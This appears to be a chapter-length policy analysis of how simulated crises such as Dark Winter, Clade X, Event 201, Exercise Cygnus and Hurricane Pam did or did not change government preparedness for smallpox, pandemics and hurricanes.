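A Senate subcommittee on emerging threats decided before 11 September to hold a hearing on Dark Winter, as its chairman, Mary Landrieu, recalls in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002). But the subcommittee needed little persuading that bioterrorism was a threat. Pat Roberts, who had led it for most of the previous three years, said he had repeatedly asked witnesses what kept them up at night, and that their first answer, apart from car and truck bombs, was bioterrorism.

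By the hearing on 25 October, the Senate had received anthrax in the mail. Landrieu thanked her staff for arranging the session without offices, telephones or fax machines. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* describes how the letters turned a specialist subject into constant news. Reporters went to the designers of Dark Winter for explanations, and NNBW's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism* quotes Larsen on how few spare beds American hospitals had.

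The exercise alone drew a little attention, from people who were already interested, and the attacks drew the rest. Dark Winter probably turned some of the fear that followed the attacks towards smallpox, although neither attack involved it. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and an official who wanted to know what a worse attack would look like could now watch a simulated one on tape.

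### What officials came to believe

Pitt Med reports that Vice President Dick Cheney also watched the videotapes, soon after the September 11 attacks, and asked for a briefing, which O'Toole and others gave him that month. The account probably came from O'Toole, who had just joined the University of Pittsburgh when the magazine published it about two years later, but it is plausible because it names the official and the month.

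According to ABC News' *Cheney Thought He Had Lethal Anthrax Dose* (2008), which reports a book by the journalist Jane Mayer, Cheney became convinced in October 2001 that he had been exposed to a fatal amount of anthrax. If Pitt Med's date is right, the scare came too late to explain why he asked for the briefing, though it may explain why he stayed worried. The attacks of 11 September are the obvious reason for the request, and nobody has reported that he asked about Dark Winter in the eleven weeks before them.

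Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the full Armed Services Committee, told the October hearing that he had seen the film and remembered Nunn's dilemma over where to send the vaccine. He had since discussed vaccinating the whole population with President George W. Bush. He said the decision was not easy because the vaccine would kill some people. He supposed that it might kill one in a thousand, which he calculated as 10,000 deaths per 100 million people vaccinated. The correct figure at that rate is 100,000.

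Both figures were far too high. J. Michael Lane, who had directed smallpox eradication at the CDC, later estimated with colleagues that vaccinating everyone in the country would cause at least 125 deaths, according to Science News' *The Vaccinia Dilemma*. Levin had remembered the vaccine shortage that the exercise dramatised, but had no accurate idea of the vaccine's risk. The exercise would not have given him one, because in its script the vaccine kills 200 people after at most 16.5 million doses, a death rate more than twenty times Lane's estimate.

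There is no survey of what the players or the senators thought beforehand. Dark Winter seems to have changed the players' beliefs about their own readiness, judging by what they said soon afterwards. It's hard to find a belief that Dark Winter gave the senators or Cheney that they didn't already hold and wouldn't have formed after the attacks anyway.

### The orders for vaccine

The CDC had started buying new smallpox vaccine in the last months of the Clinton administration. On 20 September 2000 it signed an agreement with OraVax, which became part of the British firm Acambis. According to LeDuc and Jahrling's *Strengthening National Preparedness for Smallpox*, the company would make 40 million doses, start delivering them in 2004 and continue production until 2020, with room to make more in an emergency. O'Toole and Inglesby knew about this contract, because one of their slides for the first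 meeting lists it.

In September 2001 the CDC renegotiated the contract, and Acambis agreed to deliver 54 million doses by late 2002. On 28 November the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that Acambis and Baxter, an American company, would make another 155 million for $2.76 each. The government also had 15.4 million old doses, and early tests suggested that it could dilute them to make 77 million. HHS (2001) put the total at 286 million, enough for everyone in the country.

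Pitt Med makes the strongest claim for Dark Winter's influence, that the government ordered new vaccine "within the week" after O'Toole and others briefed Cheney. The magazine cannot mean the November contract, which came two months later, after weeks of negotiation. The September change fits the date, but it added 14 million doses and brought forward the deadline under a contract that already allowed for both, and there is no public record of Cheney asking for it. So soon after the September 11 attacks, the CDC might have made the same change even if nobody had held the exercise. The magazine is also unreliable on vaccine, because it reports that most of the old doses turned out to be useless, while HHS said they had kept their strength.

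Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, explained the November order by telling reporters there had been "considerable discussion since September 11" about smallpox as a weapon, according to PBS (2001). HHS did not mention Dark Winter in its announcement.

The size of the order is better evidence that Dark Winter mattered. In the script's news summaries for 15 December, politicians of both parties attack the government for not having enough vaccine to immunise the entire population. Five months after the exercise, Thompson promised every American a dose "with his or her name on it". The CDC's own modellers had recommended a much smaller stockpile. In *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) imagined an attack that infected 100 people and calculated that quarantine and vaccination together could end the outbreak after about 4,200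 cases. Health workers in past outbreaks had typically used 2,155 doses per case, which would come to about 9 million. Meltzer's team judged that 40 million would be adequate.

The CDC's estimate was not disinterested either. Its figure of forty million matched the number of doses already on order, and one of the modellers, James LeDuc, had helped write the article describing that contract. Thompson's promise also has a simpler explanation. Americans had just spent a month worrying about whether there were enough antibiotics, and no politician would have wanted to explain why some families could have smallpox vaccine and others could not. Dark Winter had put that argument in front of officials before they needed it. It may have made the order larger or quicker, but the anthrax letters would probably have led to a big order anyway.

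### How fast smallpox spreads

Whether the country needed so much vaccine depended on how many people each patient would infect. The designers of Dark Winter chose ten. Starting from 3,000 infected people, the next three rounds of infection produced about 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million cases. If each patient had infected three others instead, the last round would have produced 81,000. No other assumption in the exercise mattered nearly as much. Meltzer's team found the same in their model, where doubling the rate of spread increased the number of cases after a year more than a hundredfold if nobody intervened.

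Lane thought ten infections per patient was far too high. He said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, if any, and usually only after long contact. People with smallpox are not infectious until they have symptoms, and by then most feel too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would effectively isolate the sick. Meltzer and colleagues used a rate of three and considered even that notably higher than most historical averages.

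O'Toole and her colleagues had taken their figure from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, some of which were alarming. In 1970 a German engineer who had returned from Pakistan infected others from his hospital bed, and 19 people fell ill, including one who had only walked into the lobby by mistake. In Poland in 1963, 99 people fell ill before doctors worked out what was wrong with the first patient. Some modelling also supported a high figure. CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001) reports a study in *Nature* by Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, of a British government laboratory, who estimated that each patient could infect 10 to 12 others before the authorities recognised the disease. For spread in the community they estimated four to six.

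These estimates conflict less than they appear to. Smallpox spread fastest in hospitals where nobody had recognised it, and the European outbreaks people remember are the ones that spread widely. Ten new cases per patient is a defensible estimate for the first few days. In Dark Winter, however, the whole country knows about the epidemic from 9 December. Schools have closed, people are avoiding shops and health workers have vaccinated millions, yet the projection keeps multiplying cases by ten until February, as if none of this had slowed the spread.

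The anthropologist Ronald Barrett makes a different criticism in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*. He traces the exercise's assumptions largely to one European outbreak, in Yugoslavia in 1972, which mainly affected poor and marginalised Albanian communities in Kosovo. He argues that the designers borrowed the outbreak's numbers but ignored the social conditions behind them. If he is right, the transmission rate of ten partly reflected those communities' poor living conditions and would not transfer easily to a shopping mall in Atlanta.

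The 2002 paper on Dark Winter had already addressed part of this, stating that its assumptions "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". This is reasonable for an exercise meant to show how leaders make decisions, and a slower epidemic might not have put the players under enough pressure in two days. But people repeated the figure of a million deaths without the caveat. Scientific American reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, referred to Dark Winter several times. He later cited it in the notes to Chapter 26 of his memoir.

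O'Toole and Inglesby also used a lower transmission rate in Atlantic Storm, another smallpox exercise they helped run in January 2005. They assumed that each patient would infect three people at first and 0.25 in the next round, according to planning notes from the Center for Health Security (2022). Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* called the rate of three relatively conservative. The change is hard to read as a defence of Dark Winter's rate of ten, though it isn't an admission that ten was wrong.

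A high rate of spread makes ring vaccination look hopeless, because health workers have too many contacts to find. In the Dark Winter script, they give up when 16,000 patients have an estimated 1.6 million contacts. Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues (2004), in *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control*, concluded from their own model that the method could contain an outbreak if doctors diagnosed cases quickly, though ending it might still take a long time. They noted that experts disagreed about the basic rate of spread.

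Even so, the criticism weakens the case for a stockpile much less than the case for vaccinating people in advance. If smallpox spreads slowly, the government has wasted a few hundred million dollars on spare vaccine, whereas vaccinating healthy people against an attack that never comes would kill some of them. O'Toole told the senators that enough vaccine, delivered quickly, would "take smallpox off the table" as a weapon of mass destruction, and she did not ask for advance vaccination. HHS took the same position in November 2001, when it said that complications from the vaccine were a greater danger than an outbreak and that it would use ring vaccination if one occurred.

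### The vaccination campaign of 2002–03

A year later the government changed its mind. On 13 December 2002 Bush announced that the armed forces would vaccinate about 500,000 troops and that civilian health workers could volunteer for vaccination. The government hoped to vaccinate about half a million volunteers at first, then up to ten million health and emergency workers. Scientific American gives the civilian target as 10.5 million.

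Its article describes the plan as partly based on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and calls Dark Winter the gravest of the scenarios. D. A. Henderson, who led the worldwide eradication of smallpox, had also founded the Johns Hopkins centre that designed the exercise, and BioWorld (2002) quotes a biostatistician who called him "the key person in smallpox policy in the White House". But Henderson had been warning about smallpox since the 1990s, and officials listened because of his part in eradicating it.

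The timing also counts against Dark Winter as the main cause. Cheney had known about the exercise for more than a year, during which the government's policy was not to vaccinate in advance. The new development in late 2002 was the preparation to invade Iraq. The CIA believed Iraq was one of four countries with undeclared samples of the virus, according to BioWorld. Dark Winter may have helped officials imagine what Iraq might do with them, especially since a defector in the script blames Iraq for the attack, but the coming war explains why they acted when they did.

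The civilian campaign failed. About 40,000 people volunteered, less than a tenth of the number the government wanted in the first stage and less than half a per cent of the full target, though about as many as Lane had thought sensible. Many hospitals and health workers doubted that an attack was likely, and Congress did not pass a law to compensate people harmed by the vaccine until April 2003. By then doctors had found inflammation of the heart in some of those vaccinated, and at least three people had died of heart attacks soon afterwards, though nobody could show that the vaccine was the cause. In March the CDC told people with heart disease not to volunteer. American forces found no smallpox in Iraq. The armed forces could order their members to be vaccinated, and had vaccinated more than 400,000 people by the summer.

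Officials who had seen Dark Winter were asking nurses who had not seen it to accept a small but real risk from the vaccine. The nurses were judging the danger of smallpox from ordinary experience, and nobody had caught the disease in the United States since 1949. An exercise for a dozen players and 60 observers could not change their judgment, and the news coverage of it had been about a vaccine shortage that the government had already fixed.

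### The stockpile since

The smallpox vaccine stockpile is easier to count than most changes that people attribute to imagined crises. Acambis delivered 182.5 million doses, and the CDC later agreed to buy 10 million more, according to FDAnews' *U.S. CDC to Order 10 Million More Doses of Smallpox Vaccine*. But the programme that produced those doses began in 2000, and the attacks of 2001 account for most of its growth.

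The exercise's designers were not satisfied. In *Rethinking Smallpox*, Weiss, Weiss and colleagues (2004) still argued that policy makers had not adequately considered a competent smallpox attack. The paper appeared in a journal section that Henderson, Inglesby and O'Toole edited.

Nobody has attacked the United States with smallpox, so there is no real attack to show whether the response would be better. Thompson hoped that the stockpile would deter terrorists, and it may have, but perhaps no terrorist had the virus. The anthrax letters arrived about four months after the exercise, too soon for much to have changed. That October, O'Toole told the senators that giving the public enough information had been a challenge in Dark Winter and that the government needed to "do better than we are doing now".

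The nearest thing to a test came in 2022, when mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread in the United States. The government had more than 100 million doses of the Acambis vaccine, which probably offered some protection. Health officials used very little of it because of its side effects, and people queued for a newer vaccine that was in short supply.

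## Pandemic exercises before Covid-19

The disaster imagined in Dark Winter never happened, but Covid-19 tested the exercises that governments had held to prepare for a pandemic. The American and British governments rehearsed pandemics in the years before December 2019, when people in Wuhan, China, began falling ill with a new coronavirus. The disease killed more than a million Americans and more than 225,000 people in the United Kingdom.

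In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and the United Kingdom second. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which helped to produce the index, is the successor to the centre that designed Dark Winter, and it ran two of the three American exercises described here.

### Clade X

On 15 May 2018, ten players met in Washington to act as the president's advisers during a simulated pandemic. Eight were former senior officials, and one, Susan Brooks, was a serving member of Congress. Thomas Inglesby, who led the meetings, and Tara O'Toole, who played the secretary of homeland security, had both helped design Dark Winter.

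The centre summarised the plot in *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018). A respiratory disease breaks out in Germany and Venezuela. A fringe group that wants to reduce the world's population engineered the virus by combining a human parainfluenza virus, which usually causes colds, with parts of Nipah, a far deadlier virus carried by bats. There is no vaccine. Within a year 150 million people are dead, 15 million of them Americans.

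About 150 officials, academics and policy experts watched in the room, and the centre streamed the day-long exercise live. Inglesby wrote in the World Economic Forum's *6 ways countries can prepare for the next infectious disease pandemic* (2018) that, as far as he knew, the public had never been able to watch such an exercise live before.

The centre ended the day by presenting six goals for the United States:

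- develop vaccines and drugs for new diseases in months, not years
- build a stronger global system for health security
- build a national public health system that can manage a pandemic
- plan how to use every hospital and clinic in a catastrophe
- agree an international approach to research that could cause pandemics
- prepare national security officials for infectious disease

The players can't have contributed much to this list, because the centre's staff planned to spend the following weeks analysing the discussions. Clade X was mainly a way to present conclusions the organisers already held. The centre later ran the scenario again for a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, with Brooks and another serving member of Congress, Ami Bera, among the players.

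Days before the first Clade X exercise, which was meant to get national security officials to take disease more seriously, the White House broke up the National Security Council office responsible for global health security and moved its staff into other teams. John Bolton, the national security adviser, later defended this as a merger that left the expertise in place.

### Crimson Contagion

HHS, the federal health department, held its own exercise the following year. A slide the City of Chicago (2019) showed its board of health lists four stages: an internal tabletop exercise in January, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a seminar for federal agencies in May and a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. In a functional exercise, people do their real jobs from their usual offices or emergency centres, without moving patients or equipment.

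The Crimson Contagion exercise imagined an outbreak of H7N9, a strain of bird flu that had infected people in China since 2013. In the script, the virus starts to pass easily from person to person, tourists carry it out of China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The World Health Organization declares a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, and by then planners expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise*, a page by IEM, the contractor that invented the patient data, describes Crimson Contagion as the department's most extensive functional exercise, with 12 states taking part.

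HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) describes what went wrong in the exercise. The laws that put the department in charge of a pandemic were inadequate and sometimes conflicted. No fund was big enough to pay for the response. Agencies were unsure of their roles, and the country could not make or import enough masks, needles and other supplies. These findings were much more specific than those from Clade X, probably because the participants were serving officials who had to find the money and the masks themselves.

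The draft was for official use only. The public learned of it in March 2020, when the *New York Times* obtained a copy. According to a HuffPost article that month, the newspaper reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons.

### Event 201

On 18 October 2019 the Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held Event 201 in New York. The 15 players came mostly from business and public health. They included executives from Lufthansa, UPS and Johnson & Johnson, as well as Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser, and George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency. The organisers invited the public to watch online.

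The imaginary virus was a coronavirus modelled on SARS, the disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003. The virus passes from bats to pigs and then to farmers in Brazil. Unlike SARS, it spreads easily from people who are only slightly ill. There is no vaccine in the first year, and 65 million people die within 18 months. According to a copy of the script on RallyPoint, a social network for members of the American armed forces, the pandemic will continue until there is a vaccine or 80 to 90 per cent of the world has been exposed.

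Covid-19 was milder than the scenario. It has caused roughly 22 million more deaths than normally expected, and vaccines were available within a year. But the organisers had chosen the right family of viruses and a disease that people could spread without knowing they were ill, which is what made Covid-19 so hard to stop.

Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in October 2019, led its organisers to issue seven recommendations on 17 January 2020. They wanted governments to plan with companies how to use corporate supplies and transport, build up international stocks of medicines, and spend more on making vaccines and tests. They also called for work to limit the economic damage and counter false information. Chinese scientists had already published the genetic sequence of the new virus by then, so the recommendations came too late to affect preparations for it.

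The organisers' recommendation that countries keep travel and trade going might have done harm if governments had followed it. The organisers warned that fear had led to unjustified border measures in earlier outbreaks, yet Taiwan and South Korea, which controlled Covid-19 well in 2020, both restricted travel early. The players in New York included representatives of an airline and a hotel company, but the advice probably owed more to the orthodox public health view at the time that closing borders did little good.

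### What the United States had by early 2020

In early March 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks the country would need in a full pandemic. The Crimson Contagion exercise had exposed the shortage seven months earlier. Congress did not pass emergency funding until 5 March. HHS led the response until mid-March, when President Donald Trump handed coordination to FEMA, the disaster agency. The government was therefore still settling who was in charge after the pandemic had begun.

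Covid-19 testing went wrong in a way that an influenza exercise was unlikely to reveal. The CDC sent out faulty test kits in early February, and most state laboratories could not test for the new virus for weeks. The officials in Crimson Contagion did not have to develop a new test, because the CDC had been able to test for H7N9 since 2013.

The United States did achieve the first goal from Clade X, a new vaccine in months, when regulators authorised two in December 2020. But the vaccines depended on years of earlier research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA, and on billions of dollars the government spent after the pandemic began. There is no sign that the exercise speeded up the research or the spending.

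It is unfair to blame officials for not fixing the mask supply between August 2019 and January 2020, since a normal federal budget takes longer than that. In September 2019 Trump signed an order to modernise influenza vaccine production, though it isn't clear that the exercise prompted it, and the order did not help against a coronavirus. HHS has less of an excuse for keeping the findings to itself, because hospitals could at least have counted their masks if they had known about the shortage in October.

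### Three British exercises

The British record is fuller because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, could compel people to hand over documents and testify under oath. She published its first findings in July 2024 in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024).

British officials had been rehearsing since 2003, when Exercise Shipshape dealt with SARS. Its lessons included contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment, extra hospital capacity and a plan for care homes, all of which would also have been relevant in 2020. Most of the large exercises that followed were about influenza. More than 5,000 people took part in Winter Willow in January and February 2007, and that November the government published a national framework for an influenza pandemic.

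Swine flu, a real influenza pandemic, came two years after Winter Willow. An official review called the British response "proportionate and effective", but warned that a worse virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff. Swine flu was mild for most people, and Hallett concluded that it gave the government a false sense of security. Winter Willow may have helped with the response, but the virus was too mild to show how much.

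In February 2016 officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus that had spread through South Korean hospitals the year before. In the scenario, three patients arrive in London with symptoms, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants asked how South Korea had coped, and discussed whether to isolate people in hotels or let them stay at home. They agreed on 12 actions, including developing a test that laboratories could scale up, writing a briefing paper on South Korea and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation.

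The Department of Health was supposed to assign each action to someone but never did. Christopher Wormald, its most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that staff had partly carried out some of the actions. Nobody wrote the paper on South Korea.

In Exercise Cygnus, held from 18 to 20 October 2016, more than 950 people rehearsed Britain's response to the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. Ministers and officials held four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), officials listed 22 lessons and concluded that British plans and capability were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

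Cygnus's organisers recognised weaknesses in the exercise. According to a document given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the players relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would react, partly because the exercise had no rolling news coverage. Dark Winter, by contrast, had included fake television reports.

### What happened to the lessons

Ministers discussed Cygnus in committee in February 2017 and set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board the next month to act on it. The committee never met again. The board was meant to finish by early 2018, but it missed that deadline and did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. The table shows what became of the main recommendations.

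| Recommendation | Exercise | Position when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Draft emergency law for a pandemic | Cygnus | Written |
| Plans for handling excess deaths | Cygnus | Partly done |
| Plans to expand hospital and social care | Cygnus | Unfinished |
| New version of the 2011 influenza strategy | Cygnus | Unfinished |
| Test for MERS that laboratories could scale up | Alice | Testing system still suited only to small outbreaks |
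| Briefing paper on South Korea | Alice | Not written |
| Comparison of quarantine and self-isolation | Alice | Not done |

In June 2020 an official progress chart listed 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus as incomplete. That October, after a leak to the *Guardian* made the findings public, ministers told Parliament that they had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Both statements can be true, because ministers could have acted on a recommendation without completing it. One lesson was that family doctors and other primary care services would need to treat many more people, and officials responded by holding another exercise, Pica, in September 2018.

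The ministers cited the draft law as an example of success. It became the basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. This is the clearest case of an exercise helping to produce a change that a government then used in a real pandemic. The Act gave officials useful powers, such as registering retired doctors quickly, but it was less important than it sounds because the legal basis for England's first lockdown was an older law, the Public Health Act of 1984.

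Care homes are the saddest example of a lapse. Ministers had been warned after Cygnus that the plan to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care would need far more support than the care system could give. In March and April 2020 hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many without a Covid-19 test. It is hard to say how many more residents would have lived if officials had finished the plans, because staff and visitors also brought the virus into homes.

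Officials mostly blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work in all four nations from late 2018. Planning for an imagined crisis with a set date had displaced planning for one without. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit" for Covid-19, because the government recruited 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the pandemic. Hallett accepted some benefits, but the readiness board had missed its deadline before Yellowhammer became a heavy burden.

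### Whether planners prepared for the wrong disease

Hallett's best-known finding is that the United Kingdom "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The influenza plan of 2011 said that trying to stop a new influenza virus would waste resources, because it would spread too quickly. Cygnus therefore began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic, when the disease was already everywhere and the players had no chance to contain it. No British exercise before 2020 included mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown, so the government had to invent them all during the emergency. The stockpile of protective equipment was also designed for influenza and had no gowns.

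Ministers made the same excuse in October 2020, saying that Cygnus was not meant to cover other kinds of pandemic or ways of preventing widespread transmission. That is true, but it hardly defends the people who chose the scenario.

The usual reply is that many of the gaps were not specific to influenza. Hospitals had few spare beds in an ordinary winter, and any respiratory pandemic would have filled them. Staff would have been off sick, mortuaries would have run out of space and care homes would have needed help. Better local plans would have helped whatever the virus, but only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus, and the Local Government Association did not hear of Alice until 2022.

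This reply is right, and the record supports a stronger one. British officials had rehearsed coronavirus outbreaks several times, including in Shipshape and Alice, and did not act on many of the lessons. The influenza scenario did not stop people from asking the right questions either. At the meeting in February 2017, ministers agreed to consider whether asking non-essential workers to stay at home would slow transmission, and to look at more radical measures. Officials then left both out of the readiness board's work plan. Choosing a different disease for Cygnus would have made little difference if nobody followed up the results.

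The choice of disease still limited what officials thought about. Alice simulated a coronavirus outbreak with only 50 patients, while Cygnus simulated a nationwide influenza pandemic. As Hallett points out, nobody combined the two scenarios and asked how to slow a new disease spreading on the scale of a pandemic.

South Korea had lived through a real outbreak of MERS, the disease that Alice simulated. It then built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories, and in early 2020 it quickly found and isolated people with Covid-19. After Alice, British officials did not write the briefing paper. The comparison is imperfect because the two countries differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that governments respond more to real disasters than to simulated ones. South Korea also used exercises. In December 2019 its disease control agency ran a small one about a family who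 return from China with an unexplained pneumonia. The agency used it to work out how to test for an unknown coronavirus, and the country already had laboratories that could use the results.

Trust the Evidence, a newsletter by two researchers critical of lockdowns, disputes that these were gaps. Its article *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* argues that Hallett assumes isolation and travel restrictions work, and that there is little evidence they do against respiratory viruses that have become endemic (permanently established). The criticism of her method is fair, since she did not test in this part of the Inquiry whether the measures worked. But the virus was not endemic in January 2020, when South Korea and Taiwan acted, and the objection doesn't apply to the findings on care homes or equipment.

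Hallett agreed with two of her expert witnesses that it would not be reasonable to expect the country to be fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale. She concluded that it would have been "far better prepared" if officials had acted on the exercises. This was a judgement about capacity, and she did not estimate how many lives acting on them would have saved.

### Pegasus

Hallett recommended a pandemic exercise for the whole United Kingdom at least every three years. She also wanted governments to publish the findings within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. The government replied in January 2025 and held Exercise Pegasus that autumn.

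Officials designed Pegasus with several of her criticisms in mind. The disease was an invented enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. According to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament, the players dealt with the disease's emergence on 18 September 2025, containment on 9 October and mitigation, meaning limiting the damage, on 30 October. Unlike the players in Cygnus, they had to try to stop the disease. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments, local forums and thousands of other people.

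Some old problems had already reappeared in Exercise Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to prepare for Pegasus. *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ, reported complaints from 17 participating local forums about inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025), a progress update, said that officials were writing a pandemic plan for social care to test in Pegasus. Cygnus had shown the need for such a plan nine years earlier.

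Live play ended on 5 November 2025, so Hallett's timetable would have required a report by February 2026. Instead, a minister told the House of Lords in January that the government would hold a further phase on recovery in summer 2026 and publish one report on all four phases that winter. Hallett was trying to prevent a wait of more than a year between the first three phases and the report, though the government can argue that the exercise isn't over until the last phase ends.

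Some early findings went into the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, published on 25 March 2026, which replaced the 2011 plan. According to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, the strategy provides for large-scale testing and contact tracing, larger stocks of testing materials, and a draft bill that covers all kinds of pandemic, not just influenza. These measures address Hallett's main criticisms, but most also follow directly from Covid-19, and the announcement did not separate the lessons of Pegasus from those of the real pandemic. Hallett had also recommended abolishing the system in which one department leads on each kind of emergency, but in December 2025 a health minister told Parliament that the government was still using it.

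### How researchers have measured exercises

The British record shows that officials can learn something from an exercise and not act on it. There is little research on whether people who have taken part in exercises respond better in a real emergency.

Reviews of health-emergency exercises mostly agree on the short-term effects. In a 2017 review, Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants generally reported more knowledge and confidence afterwards, and that exercises helped organisations spot weaknesses in their plans. But few researchers checked months later whether anyone had fixed those weaknesses, and even fewer compared how participants and non-participants performed in a real emergency. Most articles in the 2025 review evaluated a single exercise, which suggests that this has not changed much.

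The later study of the Manchester Arena bombing by Skryabina and colleagues is one of the few to compare health workers who had taken part in exercises with colleagues who had not. Those with exercise experience felt better prepared for the attack. That's encouraging, but hospitals may choose their keenest or most experienced staff for exercises, and people are poor judges of their own performance.

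The gap exists partly because nobody knows when the next emergency will come, and researchers can't randomly choose which cities rehearse first. Without waiting for a disaster, though, they could measure whether officials carry out the recommendations. The chart showing 14 unfinished lessons from Cygnus was one such measurement, but the public saw it only because of the Inquiry. Under Hallett's rule on publishing action plans, anyone could make the same count after every exercise.

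### The conspiracy theory about Event 201

The organisers of Event 201 put a recording of the exercise online, and conspiracy theorists later used it against them. In January 2020 people who found the recording noticed that a foundation run by Bill Gates had helped to simulate a coronavirus pandemic weeks before a real one. Some said that Gates had predicted 65 million deaths from the new virus, and others that he had planned the outbreak. Both ideas spread widely, and *Plandemic*, a film series that made false claims about Covid-19, used Event 201 in its second instalment in August 2020. The organisers had also called on governments and companies to fight false information, which gave believers a reason to dismiss any correction as part of the plot.

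The Center for Health Security replied on 24 January 2020 that Event 201 had not been a prediction, that its virus was fictional and that the figures used to model the virus did not match the new disease. The center's page on Clade X now opens with a similar notice that the scenario and the numbers in the model were fictional.

The coincidence is less surprising than it looks. Scientists had worried about coronaviruses since SARS, and anyone designing a realistic pandemic had only a few families of virus to choose from. Clade X and Crimson Contagion used other viruses, and hardly anybody accuses their organisers of anything. But not everyone who has seen a clip of the exercise will see a denial. When Pegasus ended, a blogger called biologyphenom asked whether it was a prelude to something in 2026, citing Event 201 as the precedent.

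Keeping exercise findings secret has not protected officials from suspicion. The British government withheld the findings of Cygnus from the public until 2020, and newspapers then presented them as proof of a cover-up. The Royal College of Nursing and the owners of private care homes might have used the findings but had not been able to read them.

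## Hurricane Pam and other accurate rehearsals that changed little

Thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans on 29 August 2005, officials rehearsed for a very similar imaginary storm, which they called Hurricane Pam. Responders used parts of the Pam plan during Katrina, and the exercise's most alarming forecast was badly wrong, so the common description of Pam as an accurate warning that nobody used is only partly true.

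### Five years of asking for money

In September 1998 Hurricane Georges was heading for Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. Much of New Orleans lies below sea level behind levees, embankments that keep water out but would also trap a flood inside. In August 2000 state officials asked FEMA to pay for a plan to deal with a direct hit, and the agency did not respond, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina.

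Sean Fontenot, the state's lead planner, described the next few years to a Senate hearing (*Preparing for a Catastrophe*, 2006). FEMA hired a contractor in 2001 but told the state in January 2002 that there would be no more money. It turned down another request after Hurricane Lili that year. In November 2003 a White House official came to New Orleans for a briefing and was astonished that no plan existed. FEMA found some money the following March, on condition that the state spent it by 30 September.

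IEM, which later invented the patient data for Crimson Contagion, was the contractor for the new work and had 53 days to prepare. Emergency planners normally write a plan and then test it, but there was no time for both, so they had the players write the plan during the exercise. Fontenot had wanted the exercise to last 14 days, but FEMA thought that too expensive and cut it to eight. State officials also had to drop six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which FEMA staff believed existing plans already covered.

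### Eight days in Baton Rouge

The exercise ran from 16 to 23 July 2004 at Louisiana's emergency centre in Baton Rouge. More than 300 people took part, from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (the state's equivalent of counties) and several voluntary organisations. On each of the five main days, a weather forecaster described what the storm was doing, and IEM told the players what damage to expect. The players then split into groups to write plans for search and rescue, shelters, temporary housing, medical care, schools and debris.

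Pam had winds of 120 miles per hour and a storm surge that topped the levees, according to FEMA's press release *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004). IEM predicted that 10 to 20 feet of water would cover New Orleans, 1.1 million Louisianans would temporarily lose their homes and 61,290 people would die. The Senate chapter gives the death toll as 67,000. Fontenot remembered some federal players calling the forecast too high, though the parishes had accepted it.

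Two weeks later IEM produced a 120-page draft. IEM's *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan* (2004) opens with a warning that it is for reference only and does not represent official policy. Wayne Fairley, a FEMA official who helped run the project, did not regard it as a finished plan either, calling the result "a framework for developing such a plan" in *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006).

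### The missing buses

The planners wanted a second large exercise but never got one. They had to postpone a smaller workshop in September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. The agency had paid for the project with money left over at the end of the year, which Fontenot said federal rules did not allow it to spend on federal employees' travel.

Three smaller workshops took place, in late 2004, July 2005 and August 2005. They returned to housing, shelters and medical care, and one dealt with transport. When Katrina struck, the planners had still not addressed security, communications, command and control, or how to reunite families.

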